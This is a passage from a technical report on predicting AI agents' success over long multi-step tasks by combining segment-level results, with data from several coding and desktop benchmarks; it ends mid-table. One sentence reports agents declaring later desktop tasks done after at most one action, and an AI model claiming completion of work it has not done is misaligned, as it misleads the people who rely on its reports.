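Splitting also becomes less efficient when the surviving states differ widely in their chances of success. Suppose a tenth of the 270 states at the start of the second level always lead to success there and the rest never do. Ten restarts from one state then give the same result ten times, so the 2,700 runs provide no more information than 270 would.

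*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a related method that estimates how often a language model gives a rare harmful response. The method pauses partly written responses, groups them by how likely they seem to become harmful, and redistributes the remaining computation between the groups. Each response carries a weight that corrects for the redistribution. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate has no systematic error however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise. They tested the method on single responses, not on agents.

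*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) explains that making too few copies of each survivor increases the variance, while making too many causes the amount of computation to grow exponentially. If each survivor in the three-level example produced 20 new runs instead of ten, the number of runs would double at every level and be about a thousand times larger after ten levels. An evaluator can avoid this growth by fixing the number of runs per level and drawing their starting states at random from the survivors, a variant that *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) calls fixed effort splitting.

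AI agents also present practical obstacles. The evaluator can copy a folder of files but not a live website or a person the agent has emailed. The levels also have to run in order, because the starting states for the third repair don't exist until some runs have passed the second. The evaluator therefore loses the advantage of testing all four segments at once.

Approximating the starting states takes less compute, but the estimate may then have systematic error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a language model's internal activity, using a fitted distribution in place of the true one. Its estimates are unbiased only to the extent that the two distributions match. A canonical checkpoint is a much cruder approximation because it replaces the whole mix of starting states with a single state.

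In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) restarted agents, mostly GPT-4o, from their own successful runs. The tasks were sequential and involved command lines, Python code, logic and maths. For each task they made 100 full runs and 100 runs per segment. The observed success rate fell within the 97.5% interval predicted from the segments on all but one task, when a full run counted as a success only if the agent gave every intermediate answer correctly and in order. With samples of this size, the test could have missed errors of several percentage points.

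The predictions were much worse, and consistently too low, when Højmark and colleagues counted every full run that ended with the right answer. On seven of the ten tasks, the observed rate fell outside the interval. The agents sometimes reached the answer by skipping or reordering segments. Starting segments from the right states doesn't correct this error, because the product includes only runs that follow the prescribed route.

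### How mistakes lead to unfamiliar states

Imitation learning suggests how bad the mismatch between starting states can get. A learner trains by copying an expert's recorded actions, so it sees only states that the expert reached, much as a canonical checkpoint contains only a state that the reference solution reached. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting error can grow with the square of the task's length.

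A learner may have only a small chance ε of choosing wrongly at each step, measured in the expert's states, but a single mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. It has had no training there and may keep choosing wrongly until the end. In a task of T steps, an early mistake can therefore cause almost T more, and one halfway through can cause T/2. Adding these up over every step where the first mistake could happen gives about εT²/2 mistakes in total. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general upper limit as T²ε and cite cases in which the growth is quadratic.

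For example, let ε be 0.001. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the learner would make 0.1 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. If every step after its first mistake were also a mistake, it would make about 5 on average in 100 steps and about 19 in 200.

The remedy is to train the learner on states that it reaches itself. In DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues propose, the learner attempts the task and the expert supplies the right action for every state it visited. The learner then trains on these examples together with all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues found that this worked better than previous methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

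DAgger helps partly because the learner practises recovering from its own mistakes, and partly because its error rate in training comes from the kind of states it will meet when it acts alone. If that rate is ε, the learner falls short of the expert by at most uTε over T steps, where u is the largest shortfall one mistake could cause if the expert took over immediately afterwards. When the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the total shortfall grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

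Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that even without DAgger, a learner trained only on the expert's recordings can keep the growth linear rather than quadratic if its training measures error with the logarithmic loss. Their result requires an expert that always acts the same way in a given state, a learner that uses the same policy at every step, and a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, scaled for task length, did not increase on longer tasks. Quadratic growth is therefore a worst case, and an evaluator can't use it to correct a stitched estimate.

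### Matching promises to assumptions

Software verification has a way of combining segments without knowing the mix of states. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer states what each component assumes about its starting conditions and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. One component can follow another only if the first one's guarantee satisfies the second one's assumption. For the robot, picking up the bottle guaranteed that the bottle was off the table, but pouring assumed that the wrist was free to turn, so both segments could pass their own tests and still fail when run in sequence.

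Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, apply the same idea to systems that learn by trial and error. Each subsystem's specification consists of entry states, exit states, a time limit and a minimum chance of getting from any entry state to an exit state in time. Two subsystems can run in sequence if every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second. In one example, separate subsystems cross the rooms of a labyrinth, some of which contain lava, and the whole system has to reach the goal at least 95% of the time. Neary and colleagues prove that if every subsystem meets its own specification, the combined system meets the overall one.

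Guaranteeing 95% on the coding agent's four repairs in this way would require each repair to have a success rate of at least 98.7% from every permitted starting state. It then doesn't matter how often the agent arrives in each state, because the minimum covers the worst of them. But the product is now a lower limit on the success rate rather than an exact estimate, and it will be far below the true rate if a few rare starting states are much harder than the others.

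When one segment's exit states don't fit the next one's entry states, a developer can change either segment. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) reports that separately trained robot skills fail when run in sequence because each works only from a limited range of starting states. The developer can train the later skill on a wider range, but that range may be huge because a robot can scatter loose parts almost anywhere. The developer can instead train the earlier skill to finish in a state the later one can handle.

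For a coding agent, even writing down the permitted starting states is difficult, because they would have to cover the code, the history and the remaining budget. The evaluator could test only a sample of these states, and a sample cannot establish a minimum that holds for all of them.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face the same difficulty in reverse, because they need an upper limit on success. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues obtain one by assuming that, whatever happened earlier in a run, the agent is never more likely to pass a segment than it was from the prepared checkpoint. Tests from prepared checkpoints do not check this "transport assumption". It can fail if the agent improves with each attempt, or if its own work leaves it in a more favourable state than the checkpoint.

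## Do errors compound as if each segment failed independently?

If a language model has a 1% chance of getting each token wrong, and one wrong token spoils the answer, a 100-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of being right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues, both in 2023. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) says that LeCun made the argument informally, calling such models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes", and that Dziri and colleagues proved it more formally. The argument is the product baseline with the same success rate at every step, and researchers now use it to explain why agents fail on long tasks.

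*SaaS-Bench* (2026), for example, tests agents on professional work in business software, with 10 to 20 checks in a typical task. The agents scored between 23% and 44% on the checks but fully completed fewer than 4% of the tasks. Such pass rates lead to near-zero completion only if failures are spread widely enough across tasks, although *SaaS-Bench* calls the result a "mathematical inevitability". An agent that passes 44% of checks could pass every check on 44% of the tasks and none on the rest. If failures were independent, it would complete only 0.44¹⁰, or about 0.03%, of tasks with ten checks.

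As Peng and colleagues point out, the argument assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that failures are independent, and that the agent never recovers. For text, *Beyond Exponential Decay* disputes the assumptions of equal chances and no recovery, because errors matter most at a few key tokens and models often correct themselves. If only 10 of an answer's 100 tokens carry a 1% risk of error, the answer is right about 90% of the time.

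Multiplying the success rates of individual steps sometimes gives nearly the right rate for the whole task. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) had models assess medical trials for bias, with ten answers per trial that had to be consistent with earlier answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistent on 98.88% of these questions. If its errors were independent, 89.4% of trials would have no inconsistency, and the actual figure was 89.0%. For Qwen3 32B, the prediction was 11.9% and the result 8.8%. Differences in difficulty between questions could explain that shortfall, because raising an average rate to the tenth power gives a higher figure than multiplying ten unequal rates. But these are ten judgements within one assessment, and in an agent's run, earlier steps can help or hinder later ones in many more ways.

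### Chains that succeed more often than predicted

Wan and colleagues compared the product with full runs on chains of up to 20 subtasks. To build each chain, a generator sets up a simulated web service and proposes a subtask, such as repairing a nightly data download that fails because its access token has expired. Once a run has solved it, the generator proposes the next subtask, which starts from the files and server records that the run left behind. Some early subtasks create identifiers that later ones need. A subtask enters the benchmark only if its test passes the reference solution but fails both a corrupted version of that solution and an agent that does nothing. A model weaker than the generator must also solve the subtask in at least three of ten attempts. The chains for 11 of the 13 services reached 20 subtasks.

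Each subtask also exists as a separate task. In a chain, the agent starts from the beginning and receives a single instruction describing the final goal. To pass, it must leave the service in the right state and return the right answer in a structured form. Wan and colleagues ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks (241 separate subtasks and 226 chains).

The models succeeded 74.4% of the time on the 20-subtask chains, excluding two services whose chains no model passed. The rate predicted from the separate subtasks was 41.4%. The horizon residual is ln(0.414/0.744), or −0.59, so full runs succeeded 1.8 times as often as predicted. For chains of two, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%, so adding 18 subtasks lowered the observed rate by only about ten percentage points. The gap remains when the two services are included. The models then succeeded 60.9% of the time,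 and the predicted rate would be at most 52%, assuming a prediction of 100% for both services.

Part of the gap probably comes from the grading. The test for a chain covers only the final answer, the final state, and the earlier results that later subtasks depend on. Wan and colleagues kept such dependencies sparse, so the agent can skip some of the work. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. The product also includes a final answer for each of the 20 separate subtasks, while a chain requires only one.

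A prediction of 41.4% over 20 subtasks implies a success rate of about 95.7% on each, so seven subtasks would give roughly 73%. If the chains effectively tested only seven subtasks, independence could account for the whole result. The earlier experiments by Højmark and colleagues fit this explanation. Multiplying the subtask success rates gave about the right prediction when every intermediate answer counted, but too low a prediction when only the final answer did.

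Wan and colleagues also suggest that success is correlated within a run, because a model that does well on a service's early subtasks tends to do well on its later ones. Their prediction already accounts for differences between models and services, so those differences can't explain the correlation. Either some runs go better than others throughout, or early work makes later work easier, for instance because the agent has already learned how the service handles access.

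The strongest models' results varied little from run to run. Across all tasks, their average success rate was only 2 to 4 points higher than the share of tasks they passed on all five attempts, so they passed most tasks either every time or never. If such a model always fails a subtask given alone but passes a chain that contains it, the chain either doesn't require that subtask or makes it easier.

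The result comes from only nine services, and two of them account for most of the failures. The models passed 4.2% of their 20-subtask runs on one and 17.9% on the other. On the remaining seven they passed about 92%, roughly the same as their pass rate on a single subtask. If one of those seven had been as hard as the two hard ones, the overall success rate would have been about 65% instead of 74%.

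*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined existing desktop tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks. It graded each task and counted a chain as complete only if the agent passed every task in it. When GPT-5.5 received the tasks one at a time, it passed 63% of them and completed 31% of the chains. Independent failures would give about 27% if the three chain lengths were equally common. When it received all of a chain's tasks at once, it passed 49% of the tasks and completed 15% of the chains, compared with about 14% under independence. Claude Opus 4.7 departed further from independence in that setting, completing 11% of chains where independent failures would give about 5%.

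These task rates come from the chains themselves, so they show how failures cluster within a run but not whether separate tests would have predicted the outcome. The chains are also too short to reveal a gap like the one Wan and colleagues found at 20 subtasks.

### When correlated errors help and when they hurt

Wan and colleagues use correlation to explain why full runs succeed more often than the product of the segment success rates predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses it to explain why success falls faster than independence predicts. The effect of correlation depends on which rates are held fixed. If the segment rates are fixed, concentrating the failures in fewer runs raises overall success, just as concentrating them in fewer tasks does. For example, an agent that passes each of two segments in 80% of runs passes both in 64% of runs if its failures are independent,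 but in 80% if both segments fail in the same runs.

A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic*, models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when they received the correct earlier digits than when they generated the whole answer themselves. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* describes this kind of effect with a simple model. If q̄ is the failure rate at a step when all earlier steps are correct, and c is the strength of the effect of earlier errors, the failure rate at step t is approximately

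q̄ × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹.

The paper doesn't fit the model to data. With illustrative values of 2% for q̄ and 0.1 for c, the failure rate reaches 12% at step 20.

This rise doesn't change the chance of completing all 20 steps without an error, which remains 0.98²⁰, or 67%, because the error rate rises only in runs that have already gone wrong. If every step has to be right, those runs have already failed. An earlier mistake can push full runs below the product baseline only if the segment where it happened still passes its test, as happened with the wrongly formatted dates that the second repair left in the database.

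### Declines that look steeper than independence

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. Under the simpler of their two control programs, average success was 76.3% on tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on tasks of 2 hours or more.

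They conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts. For the prediction, they treat a task in the second group as two short tasks and one in the third group as four. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so it was predicted to pass 33% (0.758⁴) of the third group, but it passed 22%. Mistral Nemo was predicted to pass 29% of the second group but passed 12%.

On the same assumptions, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on the third group. Six did worse than predicted on the second, one of them by a fraction of a percentage point. Results on the longest tasks contradict the conclusion more clearly. These tasks take a person at least 24 times as long as the short ones. DeepSeek V3 passed 80% of them, but would have passed 17% if each were equivalent to 24 short tasks.

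The groups contain different tasks, so the comparison can't separate length from difficulty. Failure rates fitted across unrelated tasks have the same problem. A document-processing task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest groups, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

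*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* provides better evidence of a steep decline because it lengthened tasks in a controlled way. Its benchmark, HORIZON, extends some tasks in depth by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, and others in breadth by joining several tasks into one. The paper tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, in more than 3,100 runs. Success rates generally held steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, but on the robot tasks they dropped almost immediately.

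The paper's introduction attributes such declines to small error rates compounding over dependent steps. Compounding alone can't explain the robot results. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% to 7.4%, which would take about 34 independent copies of the shortest task, but the extended tasks combined only a few. Claude 4 Sonnet fell even further, from 96.3% to 3.7%. There were only 135 robot runs in total, but the gap is much too large for sampling error to explain.

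Much of the decline probably occurs because the agent has to write its whole plan before the arms move, so it can't see a mistake and correct it. In one failed plan, an arm picked up a cube and then moved to grasp a second one without letting go of the first. Testing the agent on each cube separately would not reveal this mistake, because it can only happen when the arm goes from one cube to the next.

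The choice of starting tasks can also exaggerate a decline. For the web and operating-system tests, the researchers kept tasks on which GPT-5-mini had scored 100% in a baseline run. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing each task. The tasks it passes in one run appear to have a 100% success rate, so multiplying their rates predicts no decline at any length. But the agent would complete a pair of those tasks only 64% of the time, and the shortfall would look like an effect of length.

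APIFlow-Bench and HORIZON could therefore give residuals of opposite signs for the same agent. A chain in APIFlow-Bench can require less than the sum of its subtasks, because the agent may skip some of them. A combined task in HORIZON requires more than the sum of its parts, because the agent must also switch between them and keep one from disturbing another. Agents in APIFlow-Bench can also adjust after seeing the response to each request, while the robot agent cannot. Peng and colleagues warn that two reasonable checkpoint designs could produce opposite signs even on the same tasks, which they would treat as evidence that no robust conclusion exists.

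### Where in a run agents fail

A constant error rate also predicts where runs should fail. If a run ends at its first failure and a share P of runs finish the task, then a share Pˣ should get through at least a fraction x of the task. More failures should come early, because more runs are still going then.

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and control program on 20 programming tasks that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. No combination passed more than 16.7% of its runs. In each combination, between 38% and 65% of runs scored below 30% on the required steps, and Feng and colleagues conclude that critical failures often happen early. The table compares the results for two of the models with what a constant error rate would produce, given the share of runs that completed every required step.

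| Required steps passed | Claude Opus 4.6, constant rate | Claude Opus 4.6, observed | DeepSeek-V3.1, constant rate | DeepSeek-V3.1, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 38% | 38% | 47% | 65% |
| 30% to under 60% | 24% | 20% | 25% | 13% |
| 60% to under 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% to under 100% | 8% | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 12% | 12% |

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are close to what a constant failure rate would produce, so its many low scores don't suggest that the start is especially hard. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the other two open-weight models in the study have more low scores than a constant rate would produce.

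Even that excess doesn't show that the error rate falls during a run. Runs that get far come disproportionately from easy tasks, so the failure rate across all runs can fall over time even if it is constant within each task. An evaluator who extrapolated from early failures would then underestimate how often the agent completes long tasks.

The scores in *LongCLI-Bench* also measure timing imperfectly, because they give the share of steps passed, not when the run failed. Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and found that agents often patched an error superficially, ran the same command again and repeated this until they reached the step limit. Such a run can score below 30% after using its entire budget.

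Khanal and colleagues also report that the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. They treat this as a sign of correlated errors, but errors in earlier subtasks can't explain a failure in the first one. Longer tasks may simply have harder first subtasks.

Success rates measured after each subtask are more informative. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), 61.4% of runs on three-part approval workflows were fully correct after the first part, 30.1% after the second and 22.3% after the third. Among runs that were still correct, 39% failed in the first part, 51% in the second and 26% in the third. A constant failure rate of 39% would leave 23% of runs correct at the end, close to the observed 22.3%. Multiplying a constant success rate across the parts can therefore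 match the final result even when the failure rate varies a lot from part to part.

In APIFlow-Bench, most failures came at the end. Of the 219 failed runs on the 20-subtask chains (again leaving out the two services that no model completed), 169 had put the service in the correct state and failed only on the answer they returned. The median failed run made 15 tool calls, about as many as a successful one. A constant error rate would have spread the failures along the chain. But 167 of those 169 runs came from the two hard services, so the pattern reflects those particular tasks and isn't evidence that long runs generally fail when returning the final answer.

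Siu and colleagues gave agents chains of desktop tasks, one task at a time, and found a different kind of failure late in the chain. In 15% of the failed chains they classified, the agent took at most one action on later tasks before declaring them done.

When agents fail more often late in a task, extrapolating from early segments overestimates how many runs they will complete. Suppose an agent passes each of the first 19 segments 99% of the time but gives a correct final answer in the 20th half the time. Applying the early rate to all 20 segments gives a predicted completion rate of 82%, but the actual rate is 41%.

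## What happens when an agent must build on its own earlier work?

An evaluator can measure how much an agent's own earlier work hurts its later performance by having it attempt the same segment twice, once starting from correct earlier code and once from the agent's own earlier code. *CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 chains of real bugs, 304 bugs in total, from 54 Python projects. All but three of the chains have exactly three bugs. The bugs in each chain come from one project, are in date order, and have official fixes that change some of the same files, functions or classes. Jin and colleagues accepted a chain only if its tests passed when they applied the official fixes in order.

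The agent receives one bug description at a time, in one of three modes. In the first, the evaluator installs the official fixes for all earlier bugs, so the agent begins from a canonical checkpoint. In the second, the agent works on code changed by its own earlier patches but begins a new conversation for each bug. In the third, it keeps both the code and the conversation. In these last two modes, an agent that fails to fix a bug goes on to the next one with the unfixed bug still in the code.

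Jin and colleagues ran seven models with three ways of managing the visible history: keeping all of it, summarising older messages, or leaving file reading and editing to helper models. On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier code was correct and 36.5% when they had written the earlier code themselves. The rate was lower with their own code in all 21 combinations of model and method. The table gives GPT-5.5's results, averaged over the three methods.

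| What the agent starts from | First bug | Second bug | Third bug | Every bug in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% | 23.7% |
| Its own code, new conversation | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% | 22.7% |
| Its own code, same conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% | 21.0% |

Agents succeed about equally often on the first bug in every mode because there is no earlier work to build on yet. When the agent starts from correct code, the later bugs are easier than the first, so the drop in success along the chain can't be due to harder bugs.

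The size of the fall is less certain. Jin and colleagues also break the results down by the dataset each chain came from, and those figures imply an average of about 50% on the agents' own code, not 36.5%. The rate would then fall by 7 or 8 percentage points instead of 22. Jin and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

### How one fix spoils the next

Jin and colleagues took the second and third bugs that agents had failed to fix on their own code, and checked whether the same model had fixed them when the earlier code was correct. With the full history kept within each bug, it had done so in 318 of 663 cases (48%). The share was 43% for second bugs and 52% for third bugs.

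That share proves little by itself, because an agent doesn't get the same result every time. If an agent had a 60% chance of fixing any bug, whatever code it started from, it would fix 60% of the bugs it had failed on when it tried them again. Comparing the two modes on the first bug in each chain could show how much of the share is due to chance, since both start that bug from identical code. The fall in success rates is better evidence that the agents' own earlier code caused failures.

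Some of the damage comes from unnecessary edits. In a chain from DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, the official fix for the second bug changes four files. GPT-5.5 also edited a fifth, adding a step that converts bytes to text. The third bug needs a change in that same file. GPT-5.5 fixed it when starting from the correct code, but when starting from code that included the extra edit, its patch made four previously passing tests fail.

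When Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to one shared file, the earlier patch had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In a library that converts Python classes into JSON schemas, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's patch for the second bug contained only a script that reproduced the bug. The model didn't change the file that needed fixing, and it then failed on the third bug, which was in the same file. In a toolkit for Brazilian document numbers, GPT-5.5 changed only two of the seven files changed in the official fix, and the tests for the next bug failed to load. Agents can't always avoid these omissions, because later tests sometimes depend on details that the earlier bug's description doesn't mention.

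Of the 318 failures, 40% broke a test that should have kept passing, 25% left the bug unfixed without breaking anything else, and 34% produced no usable patch or left the tests unable to run. The first group probably counts some old mistakes twice, because a test "should keep passing" if it passes in the official history, even if it tests an earlier bug that the agent never fixed.

An agent that noticed an inherited fault could repair it before going on. *SWE-Residual* (2026) provides a way to check whether agents do this. The agent starts from files that another agent submitted as complete although they fail the tests, and gets no information about the earlier attempt.

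### Why whole-chain success barely moves

The agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they built on correct earlier code and in 17.0% when they built on their own. The share fell in 17 of the 21 combinations, so the decline is probably real, but it is much smaller than the fall in the fix rate per bug. A single missed bug fails the whole chain, so the chain's result doesn't change when that miss makes later bugs harder to fix.

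GPT-5.5's results show how lopsided this is. (From here to the end of the discussion of these chains, the calculations are this report's, based on Jin and colleagues' published rates.) On its own code, GPT-5.5 fixed the third bug in 28.2% of chains and fixed every bug in 22.7%, so it fixed the third bug after missing an earlier one in only about 5.5% of chains. It missed at least one of the first two bugs in at least 59% of chains. After such a miss, it fixed the third bug at most about 10% of the time, compared with at least 56% of the time after fixing the first two.

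A stitched estimate should include only runs that haven't yet failed, but the rates of 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2% also include runs that had already failed. An evaluator who multiplied these rates would predict that GPT-5.5 completes 7% of chains on its own code, a third of the true figure.

The whole-chain rate on correct code is already a suitable stitched estimate. The agent attempts each bug separately from a canonical checkpoint, and a chain counts as a success only if every attempt in it succeeds. This is equivalent to multiplying the segment results within each chain and then averaging across chains, as Peng and colleagues recommend. The predicted success rate for GPT-5.5 is therefore 23.7%. Its full runs succeeded 22.7% of the time, which gives a horizon residual of 0.04. Over all models, the residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or 0.16.

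GPT-5.5 completed 22.7% of chains in full runs, where it worked on its own code, and 23.7% when all the earlier code was correct. Multiplying its average rates on correct code gives a higher figure, about 33% (0.612 × 0.704 × 0.759), but nearly all of the gap between that figure and the full-run rate comes from averaging before multiplying.

That error usually makes a prediction too low, but here it made the prediction too high, probably because of how Jin and colleagues chose the chains. They wanted bugs that an agent could fix if the earlier code was right, so they kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the chain's bugs on correct code, which means at least two in a chain of three.

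Suppose Qwen had a 60% chance of fixing each bug, independently of the others. Before selection, it would fix all three in 22% of chains and exactly two in 43%. Among the chains that survive selection, it has fixed all three in a third and two in the rest, so its average rate per bug is 78%. Multiplying the three averages gives 0.78³, or 47%, which is higher than the true share of 33%. The selection has removed the chains where Qwen failed to fix several bugs, and such chains normally make the product of averages too low. For an agent that tends to fix the same bugs as Qwen, the product would also exceed the actual rate. This happens with the two Claude models, which have products of about 29% and actual rates of about 22%. It does not happen with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much weaker agent, which has a product of 12% and an actual rate of 13%.

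The selection may also exaggerate how much harder it is for the agent to work on its own code, since it favours bugs that are easy to fix when starting from the official version of the earlier code.

A residual of 0.16 is small, but these chains have only two boundaries. If every boundary added the same amount, a task with 20 segments would have a residual of about 1.5, and full runs would succeed about a fifth as often as predicted. Three-bug chains are too short to show whether the amount added per boundary stays constant, grows as the damage accumulates, or shrinks as the agent gets to know the code.

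An agent can score low on a whole chain of tasks even when damage from its earlier work can't accumulate. In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 chains of 5 to 15 updates to real codebases and replaced the agent's patch with the official one after every step, so no mistake in the code could carry over. GPT-5.5 solved 49.7% of the steps, but its "chain accuracy" was 12.2%. Xu and colleagues conclude from gaps like this that solving single steps doesn't necessarily make an agent reliable over a long sequence.

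For the software chains, however, chain accuracy is the share of a chain that the agent solves before its first failure. An agent with a 49.7% chance of solving each step, independent of the others, would score about 11.5% on chains of these lengths, so GPT-5.5's result is roughly what independent failures would produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.5% of steps, which would give about 3% if failures were independent, but it scored 8.8%. Its successes probably cluster in certain projects or near the start of chains.

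### Keeping the conversation

In Jin and colleagues' chains, keeping the conversation so that agents could remember their earlier patches made almost no difference on average. Agents fixed 36.9% of bugs with it and 36.5% without it. Only GPT-5.5 clearly improved, from 42.2% to 46.8%, but it completed slightly fewer whole chains, so the extra fixes came in chains where it had already missed something. Jin and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation can't undo damage already in the code.

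They also conclude that summarising older messages makes agents less robust, because the bug-fix rate fell by 40% of its original value with summaries and by 33% without. But when working on their own code, agents completed slightly more whole chains with summaries (18.7%) than with the full history (17.0%). Even with the full history, conversations peaked at only about 64,000 tokens on average, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of a very long history.

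*No Reset* (2026) extends the comparison to existing benchmarks. The agent works through their tasks in a single session, and the evaluator compares each result with the result on the same task from a fresh start. The sequences are about ten times as long as those in ChainWorld, which have two to four desktop tasks. One possible cause of the problem, according to the paper, is that developers usually train agents on each task from a fresh context, so the agents get no reward for leaving their files in a state that helps with the next task. The paper's alternative is to continue a saved session of 100,000 tokens with six more tasks, and to reward the agent's work on each one partly for how the later ones turn out.

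### New features and old regressions

Damage can build up more over longer sequences. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed part of the development history of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, with 9 to 23 per project. Each milestone is a coherent piece of work that changes 27 files on average. The agent worked in the same codebase throughout a project and received each milestone after finishing the earlier ones it depended on. For comparison, agents also attempted each milestone separately, starting from the official code.

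The strongest models scored above 80% on separate milestones, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These percentages are partial-credit scores, not success rates. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues count the tests for new behaviour that the agent was required to fix, the number it did fix, and the number of previously passing tests that it broke. From these they calculate

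recall = fixed / required,

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1),

and the score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An average milestone has about 17 required tests and more than 6,200 that must keep passing. An agent that fixes all 17 and breaks nothing scores 100%. If it fixes all 17 but breaks 60 of the existing tests (about 1%), its precision falls to 18/78 and its score to 37.5%, and it fails the milestone even though the new feature works.

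Multiplying such scores across milestones would therefore predict nothing. The scores don't even roughly rank agents by success rate. Gemini 3 Pro fully completed the most milestones in continuous work, 13.37%, but scored only 24.25%, while the run that scored 38.03% completed 8.46%. Calculating a product baseline would require knowing how often each agent fully completes each milestone when it starts from the official code. The scores are easy to misread as pass rates, and *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "pass rates falling from 80% to 38%".

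Recall and precision are more informative separately. As a run went on, total recall kept growing at a nearly steady rate, so agents could still add the next feature about as well as before. Precision levelled off because agents introduced regressions faster than they repaired them. A broken test stays broken until the agent fixes the cause, so one early mistake can lower the score of many later milestones. Most of the milestones that agents fully completed came early and depended on few others.

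Deng and colleagues traced each test that Claude Opus 4.6 broke through the rest of the run. Late in the runs, most failures were inherited from earlier milestones or came from tests that could no longer run. A language model reviewed the causes and attributed about 57% of these events to code that was in the right place but wrong. In Jin and colleagues' study, failures came mostly from omissions, but they classified patches by which files the agent had changed, so they would not have caught a logical error in the right file.

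The drop on these milestones can't be attributed to the code alone, because the agents also kept working in the same session. Their earlier work also helped them for part of a project, when they typically needed only 0.83 times as many turns as on the same milestones attempted separately, probably because they already knew the code. Towards the end they needed more turns, as they spent more effort on debugging.

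### Code that passes but gets worse

Orlanski and colleagues measured the quality of code that agents must later build on. Their benchmark has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. The agent starts with an empty folder, writes a first version, and then extends it to meet each new specification. It begins a new conversation at every stage, so it can learn about its earlier work only from the files. In one problem, the agent builds a code-search tool that at first handles only Python, then two more languages, and later another three. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it.

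They measure quality by verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent repeated the same branches for each of seven options.

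Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues compared the erosion figure with the histories of 473 public Python projects, where erosion rose in 53%. They also calculated that erosion grows five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the two rates are hard to compare because a step is a whole new specification for the agents and the gap between two sampled commits for the human projects.

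Many of the failures involve requirements from earlier stages. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of stages, but passed both the new tests and those from earlier stages at only 14.8%. So in nearly half of the stages where it passed all the new tests, it failed at least one earlier test. The average pass rate on the most basic tests fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. Harder specifications could explain some of that fall, but we can't tell how much because no agent attempted the later stages from correct earlier code.

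Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page has results for newer models. The table gives the run with the most stages passed for each.

| Code by | New tests passed | New and old tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
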